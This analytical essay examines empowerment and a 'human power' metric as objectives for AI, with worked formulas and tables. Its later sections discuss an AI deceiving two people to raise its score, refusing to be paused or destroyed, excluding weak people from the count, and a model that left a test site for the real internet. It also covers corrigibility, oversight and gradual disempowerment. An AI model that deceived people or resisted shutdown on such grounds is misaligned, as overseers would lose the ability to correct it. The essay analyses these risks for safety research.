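An advanced AI system could plan for far more outcomes than a turtle or a person. A person who can attain any of 1,000 outcomes has about 10 bits of empowerment, and an AI system that can attain any of a million has about 20. Having a thousand times as many outcomes only doubles the score, because empowerment is logarithmic.

Copying the system avoids this limit. If each copy controls its own outcomes without interfering with the others, every copy adds another 20 bits, so 1,000 copies have 20,000 bits in total. A single system would need 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ outcomes to match them.

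Suppose 1,000 people have £1,000 each, every £1 gives its owner one more outcome to choose from, and nobody can have fewer than one outcome. An AI that maximises the plain sum of empowerment can leave the money with them or use it to run copies. At first, taking people's money reduces the sum very little, since halving someone's outcomes from 1,000 to 500 removes only 1 bit. The loss per pound grows as they get poorer, so the AI stops when each person has roughly one-fourteenth of the price of a copy.

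| Price of one copy | Money left to each person | Number of copies | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies available | £1,000 | 0 | 10,000 bits |
| £1,000 | £72 | about 930 | 24,700 bits |
| £100 | £7 | about 9,930 | 201,000 bits |
| £10 | £1 | 99,900 | 2 million bits |

In the last row, every person has only one possible outcome and therefore no choice, but the total is about 200 times as high as without copies. Maximising the average instead wouldn't help, because each new copy would raise it towards 20 bits and each person would pull it down. Maximising the minimum would give the AI no reason to make copies, but it would put the mouse on the ice, which has 0.19 bits, ahead of any person with 10 bits.

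In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom examine a similar problem for wellbeing. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets more wellbeing from resources than any human could, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. If the aim is to maximise total wellbeing, super-beneficiaries could have a claim to everything.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument conflates two cases: a single mind that gains more than a person would, and many minds that together outweigh people. The difference matters for empowerment because the logarithm limits the weight of one very capable AI but not the combined weight of many copies.

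Copying also causes trouble for institutions that treat everyone equally. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, if every copy had a vote, someone could win an election by making enough copies, and if every copy received a basic income, the payments could exhaust any budget. The summary also describes a possible bargain in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy 100,000 times larger, the human share would still be ten times everything people have today. But an AI that maximised the sum of empowerment would have no reason to keep such a bargain once it could use the last 0.01 per cent to run more copies, so designers would have to make the human share a constraint.

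They could also make copies share the weight of the original, so that 1,000 copies counted for 20 bits between them. Copying would then add no weight. But it would be hard to decide when two programs are still copies, since an AI could make small changes to each one and claim they were new agents.

Kenton and colleagues' method counts agents as one if they have exactly the same objective. This seems right for identical copies, although the combined agent would still have 20,000 bits of empowerment if its parts could act separately. But the method also merges a person and a robot in an assistance game, because both have the same reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct. An AI that made the same error could "empower" the pair by giving all control to the robot.

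### Measuring language models

The 20 bits in the example are an assumption, and measuring a real system's empowerment is difficult. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a program, EELMA, that estimates effective empowerment from records of what a language model observed and did. EELMA is trained to score how well a later observation fits the current one, first without the model's action and then with it. The average improvement from including the action shows how much the action reveals about what follows.

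Song and colleagues tested whether estimated empowerment could measure an AI system's general capability without setting it particular goals. In small text games where they could calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. Models with higher estimated empowerment also tended to earn more reward on three of the four kinds of site, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks required reasoning about prices as well as finding the right page. The correlation across all four kinds of site was 0.39.

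In another test, a model had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The negative value comes from the approximation. A monitor could therefore use empowerment to notice when an AI system gains access to something important, even if nobody has listed that kind of access in advance.

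Some high scores did not reflect competence. On the Reddit tasks, a model called Qwen left the simulated site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its attempts, and its score rose because it reached so many different pages. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. These messages counted as influence in the estimate because they depended on what the models had typed. An AI that distributed resources according to these scores would give more to models that failed in varied ways.

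The measured values also can't be added directly to the sum, because they are effective empowerment and the 20 bits are a maximum. Song and colleagues add that their measure leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which may be a large part of a persuasive AI system's power.

### Whether the AI counts itself

Taken literally, "all agents" includes the AI doing the maximising. It would be easy to empower, because it knows its own abilities and can use new hardware without teaching or persuading anyone. Salge and Polani's robot counted its own empowerment so that it would avoid damage, and the game companion gave its own empowerment a weight of 0.2. Such weights were manageable for a machine that could move and shoot, but even a small weight would give a system that could copy itself a large claim on resources.

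In Cannell's version, the AI isn't one of the agents it aims to empower, but it would still increase its own power first so that it could help others later. He calls this "probably bad news", because people couldn't tell an altruistic system from a selfish one by what it said or did. He expects the two to diverge later, over whether to help people upload their minds to computers and expand those minds, when a selfish system might already be too powerful to stop.

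If the AI excludes itself but counts other AI systems, it can use a loophole: build a second system much like itself and empower that one. A rule against counting copies would help only if it also covered successors with slightly different goals.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham close the loophole by counting only humans. They also aim to manage the balance of power between humans and AI, but acknowledge that an AI may gain more power than the people it helps. For example, an AI that does research and tells a person the results may be the only one able to understand some of them. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as the person gains power too.

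### Moral status as a reason to include AI systems

The case for including AI systems is that some may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* separates this possibility from the effects such systems might have on society. Shulman and Bostrom's argument draws on a principle of substrate non-discrimination, quoted in the summary of their paper. Under this principle, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a computer. The principle rules out excluding a conscious AI system just because it is a machine, but it doesn't show which systems are conscious.

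Being an agent is a poor guide to having moral status. A company passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, but few people think it can suffer apart from its members. A patient in a coma fails the test because they can't adapt to anything, yet they still matter morally. The test also may not show whether an AI program with a fixed policy is conscious.

Moral status wouldn't settle how much empowerment an AI system should have, either. Tom, the night watchman who didn't want to be a manager, has full moral status, and that is a reason to respect his refusal. An AI system might also have interests that more control wouldn't serve. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that some digital minds might be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status, but that present human norms wouldn't always be appropriate for them. One such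 norm is giving every individual equal weight, which developed among humans, who can't quickly make many copies of themselves as some digital minds might be able to.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. If people exclude AI systems at first and keep control, they can include them later. If they include AI systems and lose nearly everything to copies of them, they might be unable to reverse the decision. Waiting would still do harm if many AI systems were suffering in the meantime. Designers could reduce that harm with a separate rule that protects AI systems from cruelty, without adding their empowerment to the total.

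Counting only humans also leaves some cases unresolved. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human when an AI's decisions affect very large populations, along with the familiar problems of comparing futures with different numbers of people. If a person moved their mind onto a computer and made a thousand copies, anyone applying a human-only rule would have to decide whether to count a thousand people, one or none.

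## A fair aggregate of human power

Heitzig and Potham have made the most developed attempt to repair empowerment as a goal for AI. They proposed a first version in August 2025, and a year later they published a theory paper that derives most of the objective from axioms, which are conditions they think a measure of human power should meet. The objective counts only humans and replaces empowerment with the human power metric. The AI works out how well each person could attain each possible goal, combines the results into a score for each person and then a score for everybody, and then looks ahead.

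### From possible goals to one person's power

A goal here is a set of states that someone might want the world to be in, such as every state in which a lamp is on. For each possible goal, the AI predicts what a person would do if they had it and estimates how likely they would be to succeed. It doesn't try to discover which goal the person really has.

A person's capability for a goal, C, is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states. Otherwise it is

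C(now) = γ × average of C(next step)

where γ is the person's discount factor. The average covers everything that might happen next, given how the person, the AI and everyone else would act. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, with a deduction for delay. A 90 per cent chance of success in two steps gives 0.88 if γ is 0.99.

The axioms imply only part of this formula. Today's capability must depend on an average of some increasing function of tomorrow's, but the axioms don't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham say stricter axioms would be hard to defend, so they make a "pragmatic choice" and take the simplest function that works.

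A person's power, I, combines their capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so goals that a person can attain reliably count for more. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment. The two measures differ when success is uncertain. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

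The difference is larger for the box that encrypts a person's actions. The person has 3 bits of empowerment over the box's eight futures, but without the key their power is log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits.

Most of this formula follows from the axioms:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together with two technical conditions, this leads to a sum over goals.
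- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so ζ has to be above 1 once the next condition has fixed the form.
- Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Only a power of C, such as C², satisfies this.
- If a person's life splits into two independent parts, their power is the sum of their power in each. This requires the logarithm.

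The axioms don't determine how far above 1 ζ should be. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k bits, and leaving them entirely to chance gives −log₂ k. However, they also require every state to belong to at least one goal, and a person has a capability of 1 for any goal already attained, so a person's power can't fall below zero. Negative scores, including the one for the encryption box, appear only in simplified examples that count final outcomes as goals and ignore the starting state, so the argument from symmetry is fairly weak.

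### From one person to everyone

The AI combines people's power at a given moment with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. Suppose ξ is 1, one person has 3 bits and another has 1 bit. The sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, so P is about 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and P is 1. A plain sum of bits would be 4 in both cases.

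Applying the formula also gives a sensible choice among the three ways of arranging lamps for Mina and Joe. Each person's goals are the possible settings of the lamps they have switches for.

| Arrangement | Mina's power | Joe's power | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lamps each | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven for Mina, none for Joe | 7 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Four shared, both setting their switches at once | −4 | −4 | −5 |

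Shared lamps no longer score well, because the AI has to average over the goals that other people might be pursuing. Mina can't assume that Joe will leave his switches alone, so whichever of the 16 possible settings she wants, she has only a one-in-sixteen chance of getting it.

The axioms also largely determine this aggregate. The condition about delay leaves three options for counting a person's bits in the total: each extra bit can count for more than the last, the same, or less. Heitzig and Potham then require P to rise whenever power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as their order doesn't reverse. P meets this requirement only if each extra bit counts for less. They also require that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so that the AI focuses on people who lack power.

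Trades between people are still possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, with ξ = 1, the AI can offset taking one option from someone who has many by giving two to an equally powerful person, or five to someone with twice as many. For example, if Mina loses one of her 100 options, the AI could make up for it by giving five more to Joe, who already has 200.

The formula gives the most protection to a person's last choice. If Mina and Joe each have 1 bit, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reducing Joe to 0 bits makes his own term 1, so the sum is above 1 however powerful Mina becomes. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. Taking one person's last bit can't be made up by giving any amount of power to k others who also start with 1 bit, as long as

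k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

When ξ is 1, this protects Joe against one other person but not against two. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. An AI could lower the sum to 1.25, which counts as an improvement, by taking Joe's last choice and giving the other two 3 bits each. Protecting Joe against 1,000 others would require a ξ of about 10, and against everyone on Earth, about 33.

At such high values of ξ, P depends almost entirely on the least powerful person, so the objective has the same problems as maximising the minimum. Some appear even when ξ is 1. The traveller who settled on an island for good has 0 bits and adds 1 to the sum, as much as eight people with 3 bits each add together. The AI would have a strong reason to undo the traveller's choice, because the formula treats a person who gave up power the same as one who lost it.

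### Adding and removing people

Under the formula, adding any person with finite power lowers P. When ξ is 1, P is 4 for one person with 4 bits, 3 for two such people and 2 for four. Adding a newborn with 0 bits to the one-person case would lower P from 4 to about −0.09.

The same consequence follows from two of the axioms, so changing ξ wouldn't remove it. One is that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, and the other is that P falls whenever anyone's power falls. Adding a person with finite power must therefore lower P.

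Removing someone from the count therefore raises P, and the less power they have, the more P rises. Suppose two people have 4 bits each and a third has none. P is −0.17, but it rises to 3 if the third person is no longer counted. An AI that could influence who counted as human would have a reason to exclude the weakest people, whom the formula was meant to protect.

Both papers assume a fixed set of people, so this incentive doesn't arise in the cases they analyse. Someone who fell into a permanent coma would still be counted, with 0 bits, so the AI has a strong reason to prevent the coma. But over decades people are born and die, and designers would have to decide how the count changes. If the dead are dropped from the count, the AI gains from deaths. If they stay in it at 0 bits, the AI would resist even the death of someone who had lived for 500 years and decided that was enough. Heitzig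 and Potham name such questions of population ethics as a difficulty but don't work out this case.

Averaging over people would remove the automatic penalty for each extra person. But adding someone with unlimited power would then raise P, which breaks an axiom, and the AI could still improve the average by excluding people with little power.

If the formula for P also covered AI systems, it would have the useful side effect of discouraging the copying that a plain sum of empowerment encourages. One system with 20 bits gives a P of 20, while 1,000 copies give about 10.

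### Time and luck

The last stage combines P across future moments and across the different ways the future might go:

L = −log₂ average of (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ

Here γ is the AI's own discount factor and P is the value at time t. The exponent η (eta) penalises uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. The axioms also allow ignoring or favouring either one, but Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise both. They note that setting ρ to 1 lets the AI calculate L one step at a time.

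These choices affect what the AI would do. An AI maximising expected empowerment would toss a coin to give someone access to either 1,000 rooms or just one, rather than guarantee them ten. With all three exponents set to 1, the ten rooms still score 3.32 bits, but the coin toss scores only about 1, so the AI chooses the ten rooms. That suits someone who would be happy with a fairly good room, but not someone who needs one particular room among the 1,000. The formula replaces one attitude to risk with another, and the AI still doesn't know which attitude the person has.

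The order of the steps also matters. Because the AI combines power across people at each moment and then across time, it is indifferent between a world where Mina always has 3 bits and Joe always has 1, and a world where they swap every day. Heitzig and Potham also describe the reverse order, which works out each person's power over a lifetime before combining people, and can favour taking turns. They prefer the first order for mainly practical reasons, including that it lets designers compare one generation with the next.

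### How such an AI should behave

Heitzig and Potham analyse small imaginary situations to predict what the objective would lead an AI to do. In one of them, the AI decides how many buttons to offer a person, each of which attains a different goal. The person sometimes makes mistakes, but presses the right button e^β times as often as any particular wrong one, so β measures how reliably they choose. Their power is highest when the number of buttons is

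k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many buttons as possible. The table shows the difference when β is 3 and ζ is 2.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

The best menu is limited but still strangely long. With 19 buttons, the person gets what they want only about half the time, and the same is true of the best menu for any fairly reliable person when ζ is 2. Many people would prefer five buttons they could use properly. Raising ζ to about 5 would produce that menu, so designers would need to find out how much people value reliability instead of relying on symmetry. The length of the best menu is also very sensitive to β. The 2025 paper suggests values from 3 to 7 for people who make mistakes between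 0.1 and 5 per cent of the time, and over that range the best menu grows from 19 buttons to about 1,100.

A second prediction is that the AI will sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys the first order, the person's capability for the goal they have in mind is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. If it waits for two matching orders in a row, and starts again whenever they differ, capability rises to 0.96, because the AI then does the wrong thing only if the person makes the same mistake twice. Requiring three matching orders lowers capability slightly, because the extra delay reduces it more than avoiding the remaining mistakes raises it. The AI therefore asks for confirmation once. The 2025 paper had it asking twice, but that calculation left out the delay in the final,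 successful round.

This result assumes that the AI has promised to obey confirmed orders and cares only about the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that also cared about later power to ask more often, because people keep the ability to choose while it delays. They argue that it would eventually obey, since nobody can achieve a goal through an AI that never acts. Even so, the incentive to delay resembles the one that kept the copilot hovering.

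The AI would also explain how it will respond to people's choices and make that a binding commitment, because this gives them more power. In an example from the 2025 paper, it can do A, do B or let the person decide by pressing one of two buttons. If it does A, the person can attain only one goal and has 0 bits of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to respect the labels, a person who always presses the right one has 1 bit.

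But under this formula, someone who presses the right button with probability p has power log₂ 2p², which is above zero only when p is more than about 71 per cent. If they are less reliable than that, the AI scores higher by making the decision for them, even if they would rather decide badly for themselves.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. If drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, an AI that does the same avoids collisions, which would reduce people's power. The AI would normally split resources equally, unless power grows much faster than resources do. For example, if each person's power in bits were the square of their share, an AI dividing resources between two people would give everything to one of them.

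The treatment of self-harm is much less permissive. The 2025 paper considers a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it would leave them with 0 bits of power. If they could otherwise attain about 100 goals and the AI's discount factor were 0.99, the AI would provide the pill only if it estimated that the chance of their taking it at each step was below about one in a million.

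### One simulated key

The evidence that an AI can learn from this objective comes from a small experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper. A simulated person in a gridworld was stuck behind a locked door, and a robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the simulated person would behave when pursuing each goal. In the second, it used those predictions to reward the robot for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

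The robot's last step is encouraging because a helper that stayed in the doorway would have left the person trapped. But the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test the aggregate, the most distinctive part of the objective. It also doesn't show that the human power metric works better than empowerment, since assistants trained on versions of empowerment have cleared obstacles in similar worlds. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves practical tests to a companion paper.

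Heitzig has also tried a less formal version, which he describes in an online comment. It is a bot built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed to increase human empowerment but not to maximise it. The bot reasons well about this purpose but frequently tells people that it is trying to maximise empowerment. Heitzig doubts that instructions alone can make such a system safe enough. He would prefer a fixed, hand-written decision procedure that first rules out any action with more than a small chance of reducing aggregate human power, then scores the remaining actions for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and legality. Human power would then be mainly a limit on the AI rather than its goal.

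### What remains unsettled

The objective improves on empowerment by taking human error into account, setting a definite rule for combining people's power, and giving the AI reasons to keep promises and avoid concentrating power. It also weakens the incentive to brainwash people. The AI makes no assumption about what Ruth wants, for example, and considers what she would do under every possible goal, so changing her actual goal wouldn't change its forecast.

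However, treating all goals equally has drawbacks. Jill still scores higher with the three packing jobs than with engineering and teaching, because the metric leaves out Sen's requirement that people have reason to value their options. Unattainable goals also don't affect the score, so someone in constant pain who can't get relief scores the same whether they want relief more than anything else or never think about it.

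The list of goals also affects the scores. When Mina and Joe had three lamps each, Mina had 3 bits because her goals concerned only her own lamps. If her goals specified all six lamps, she would have 0 bits, since Joe's lamps would match her wishes only one time in eight. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can be distorted if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but then someone has to decide how finely the AI's world model distinguishes states. A model that tracked every coin on a tray would produce an enormous number of goals about coins.

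They also suggest giving more weight to goals a person is more likely to have and updating those weights as the AI learns. This would help Jill, but it would bring back much of the value learning the metric was designed to avoid. The AI might also regain a reason to change what people want, because it could raise their scores by making them prefer things that are easy to get.

Most of the rest depends on the AI's model of human behaviour, which determines how many options people get, how often they have to confirm an order and whether the AI trusts them to choose at all. According to the abstract of a seminar talk on Heitzig and Potham's work, an AI that fully maximised the metric would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its model of the world and the chosen definition of power. If the model overestimated how well people could use a new technology, the AI could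 leave them helpless while calculating that their power had increased. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models like this, and call for independent researchers to look for them.

Designers may sometimes want the model to be unrealistic. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make commitments, and say it isn't meant to be realistic. The 2026 paper replaces it with a milder one, but its proof about commitments covers only a single, perfectly rational person.

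The AI might also manipulate what people believe about one another. The metric measures what people would actually attain, so convincing someone that a dead switch works gains nothing. But a false belief can sometimes lead people to act in ways that help them both. The 2025 paper gives an example in which two people each choose whether to cooperate, with these chances of attaining their goals:

| Choices | First person | Second person |
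|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 75% | 75% |
| Only the first cooperates | 33% | 100% |
| Only the second cooperates | 100% | 33% |
| Neither cooperates | 17% | 17% |

Each person does best by refusing to cooperate if the other cooperates, and by cooperating if the other refuses. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other refuses, which gives a P of −3.32 when ζ is 2 and ξ is 1. If the AI convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate and P rises to −1.83, so the AI gains about 1.5 bits by deceiving them.

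Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might do this, and suggest that the better result might justify it. If the two people found out, they might disagree, and they would have less reason to believe the AI next time. One remedy Heitzig and Potham propose is a penalty that grows as people's beliefs about each other move away from the AI's own predictions. It would discourage this particular lie, but designers would have to decide how much human power, measured in bits, to give up for an honest answer.

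## Maximisation, shutdown and oversight

If an AI deceived the two people into cooperating, they might find out and object. But if the AI were far more capable than they were, they might never find out, and objecting might not help. It would then matter much more whether the AI was pursuing the right quantity, and whether people could still stop it if it wasn't.

### When the measure leaves something out

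*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies AI systems that maximise a proxy for what people want. In its model, the things people care about compete for limited resources, and the AI's goal includes only some of them. The paper derives conditions under which an AI that keeps optimising such a goal makes people worse off without limit, because it takes resources from everything the goal leaves out.

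Suppose a town divides 100 units of effort between giving its residents options and giving them comfort. The value to residents is the square root of the effort spent on options plus the square root of the effort spent on comfort. An AI counts only options.

| Effort on options | Effort on comfort | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

A weak AI that moves 30 units makes people better off, so a trial of it would have been encouraging, but a strong AI that moves all 80 leaves them worse off than at the start.

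Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment resists this problem because long-term goals converge on empowerment. He also isn't very worried about errors in estimating it. He thinks developers are less likely to use a bad approximation because it would hamper a selfish AI as much as an altruistic one.

Ruth's enjoyment of her trip and the traveller's life on the island are counterexamples to the first claim. Both use up money or freedom that the AI would try to preserve, just as comfort uses up effort in the town. The second claim leaves out who suffers from a mistake. An AI that overestimates its own control will soon fail at something and can learn from it. If it overestimates a person's control, the person fails, and the AI may remain as capable as before.

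Even random errors do more harm when an AI searches widely. Suppose all the plans it considers are equally good for people, but its estimate of each is typically off by about 1 bit in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 bits better than it is. The best-looking of 1,000 will seem 3.2 bits better, and the best-looking of a million 4.9 bits better. A more capable AI can consider more plans, so unless its estimates also improve, it will overestimate the plan it picks by more.

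### Maximising less hard

Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation as a partial remedy. Their AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(β × score)

where the score is the long-term human power the AI expects to follow, in bits, and β sets how hard it maximises. When β is 1, an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely. When β is 10, it is about 1,000 times as likely. Delaying every outcome equally leaves these odds unchanged, so the AI doesn't become careless about harm in the distant future.

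The right β depends on which mistakes are more dangerous. A low value makes the AI more likely to do things it correctly expects will disempower people. A high value makes it more likely to do things that only seem empowering, because its model is wrong or the metric misses some aspect of power. Heitzig and Potham describe this trade-off but don't propose a value.

Suppose the AI has 1,000 ordinary actions with equal scores and one disastrous action that it wrongly scores 10 bits higher. The last column shows how likely the AI is to take an action that it knows would leave people 5 bits worse off, compared with any one ordinary action.

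| β | Chance of the misjudged disaster | Relative chance of an action known to be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost zero |
| 1 | 51% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 71% |

The lowest setting makes the disaster unlikely on any one choice, but only because the AI is choosing almost at random. If it faced the same choice 1,000 times, it would still have an 86 per cent chance of causing the disaster at least once. Soft maximisation gives people more time to notice a mistake, but this helps only if they can act on it.

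Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people do better if the AI's goal can refer to everything they care about, or if they can update the goal over time. Designers can't be sure of including everything people care about, and updating the goal requires an AI that accepts correction.

### Whether a well-aimed AI needs correcting

Cannell holds that corrigibility is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right goal. He argues that nobody needs to correct the AI if empowering people is sufficient. He is less sure about designs that combine empowerment with learned human values, including his own suggestion to learn people's short-term values separately.

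The argument is valid, but designers would have to know in advance that they had the right formula, a good way to estimate it and a training process that had instilled it in the AI. If they were 95 per cent sure of each, and the three were independent, they would be only 86 per cent sure of all three. That leaves about a one-in-seven chance that they would need to correct the AI.

One critic thought the goal would have failed if people had to negotiate with the AI over a wish to die. The critic extends the point to smaller losses, since an AI that maximises power would object to anything less than the maximum. Cannell replied that the AI would also give people power over itself, and an off switch is a simple test of that claim.

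### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable two buttons for a person. One pauses the AI until the person restarts it, and the other destroys it. Each enabled button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to press it. But the person loses the AI's help while it is paused, and loses that help permanently if they destroy the AI. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the AI will enable the pause button and disable the destroy button.

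With all the exponents set to 1, the paper's long-term score is based on a penalty at each step that halves with each extra bit of power the person has. The AI tries to keep the discounted total of these penalties low. Suppose the AI's help is worth 1 bit, its discount factor is 0.99, and it expects to be paused for one step in ten. In the table, the total with neither button enabled is set to 100.

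| Buttons enabled | Chance of destruction at each step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 100 |
| Pause only | None | 55 |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 43 |
| Both | 1 in 100 | 113 |

The pause button is worth enabling because the extra choice outweighs an occasional loss of help. The AI enables the destroy button too, but only if the chance of the person using it is below about one in 500 at each step. Similarly, it would provide the coma pill only to people who were almost certain not to take it.

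How much pausing the AI will tolerate depends on how useful it is. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, its help is worth 10 bits, and it enables the pause button if the chance of being paused is below about one in 11. However, their proof raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their objective raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. Using the objective as they define it, with the exponents at 1 and the destroy button disabled, the AI permits pausing only if

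p < 1/(γ(2^d − 1))

where p is the chance of being paused at each step, γ is the AI's discount factor and d is the value of its help in bits. If its help is worth 2 bits, it tolerates being paused about a third of the time. At 5 bits the limit falls to about 3 per cent, and at 10 bits to about one in 1,000. The AI would therefore become harder to pause as it became more useful, which is the wrong direction for a superintelligence.

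The model also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, which is to stop an AI that is causing harm. The person presses the buttons at random, and the AI's help always increases the person's power, so pausing never prevents harm. An AI that mistook harm for help would make the same calculation and might disable both buttons.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI is unsure what the person wants and takes an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to allow the attempt. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out, this approach needs a correct description of the form that human rewards can take, so it too can fail if the AI's model of people is wrong.

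Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the AI would refuse only when doing so increases human power according to their metric. But people need an off switch most when the metric, or the AI's estimate of it, is wrong.

### Making correction the goal

The researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. His 2024 essay series, *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, describes a corrigible AI as one that regards itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to empower its principal, the person it answers to, to fix its flaws and mistakes. An AI that also had other goals would have a reason to resist corrections that interfered with them. Potham and Harms developed the idea in a 2025 paper, in which an AI would preserve itself only to keep its principal in control.

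Harms's AI tries to give people control over the AI itself, while an empowerment maximiser counts their control over anything. If empowerment is measured in bits, a maximiser could disable a pause button worth 1 bit and make up for it by giving the person one more yes-or-no choice somewhere else. A corrigible AI couldn't make that exchange, because the extra choice wouldn't help the person correct it. It would also have no reason to stop Ruth from spending her savings on a trip or to keep a pilot hovering, since neither the trip nor the landing makes the AI harder to correct.

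Harms also hopes that small errors would shrink over time, because a nearly corrigible AI would help its principal find and fix the remaining faults. An empowerment maximiser with a slightly wrong formula has no such reason to help anyone change the formula.

A corrigible AI is only as good as its principal, so it might help one person take power from everyone else. An objective based on a fair aggregate of human power would discourage this. Designers would also have to distinguish informing the principal from manipulating them, and Byrnes doubts that anyone has drawn that distinction properly.

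### Power on loan

People can also lose control without any AI resisting correction or trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people taking part. A government that needs workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. As AI systems take over more of the work, that reason weakens, and people may find it harder to influence institutions by voting, striking or spending their money elsewhere. The loss could build up in small steps and become impossible to reverse.

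People might gain options throughout this process. Suppose AI systems run a town's farms, clinics and courts so well that each resident can choose among 1,000 ways to live, or about 10 bits of empowerment. If the systems stopped working, or their owners cut the residents off, most of those options would disappear. Measuring what people can do with the AI's help doesn't show how much they could still do without it.

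Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan for its own failure. Its model of the world would include a chance, at every step, that it stops working temporarily or for good. Suppose it can choose between these two ways of helping:

| Plan | Power while the AI works | Power if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything for people | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Teach them to manage alone | 6 bits | 5 bits |

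An AI that expects never to fail chooses the first plan. With the penalty and discount factor from the button example, it switches to the second plan, teaching, if it assumes a chance of permanent failure above about one in 6,500 at each step. Heitzig and Potham would set that chance much higher, at more than one in 100 for that discount factor, so the AI would strongly prefer to teach. Teaching also makes the AI easier to pause, because people would lose only 1 bit without the AI instead of 10.

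In a second version, the AI assumes that it may become corrupted and try to reduce human power. This could give it a reason to leave people the means of destroying it, which the button model lacks. Heitzig and Potham don't work out that case, however.

Both versions prepare for the failure of one system, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about many systems that work as intended. Even if a clinic's AI prepared its patients perfectly for its own breakdown, they would still have less influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes.

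### Telling a helper from a rival

Cannell concedes that an altruistic AI would at first gather power just as a selfish one would. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be altruistic or selfish, and that an altruistic AI would always behave well in a trial, while a selfish one would do so 99 per cent of the time. If the AI behaves well, the chance that it is altruistic rises only from 50 to 50.3 per cent.

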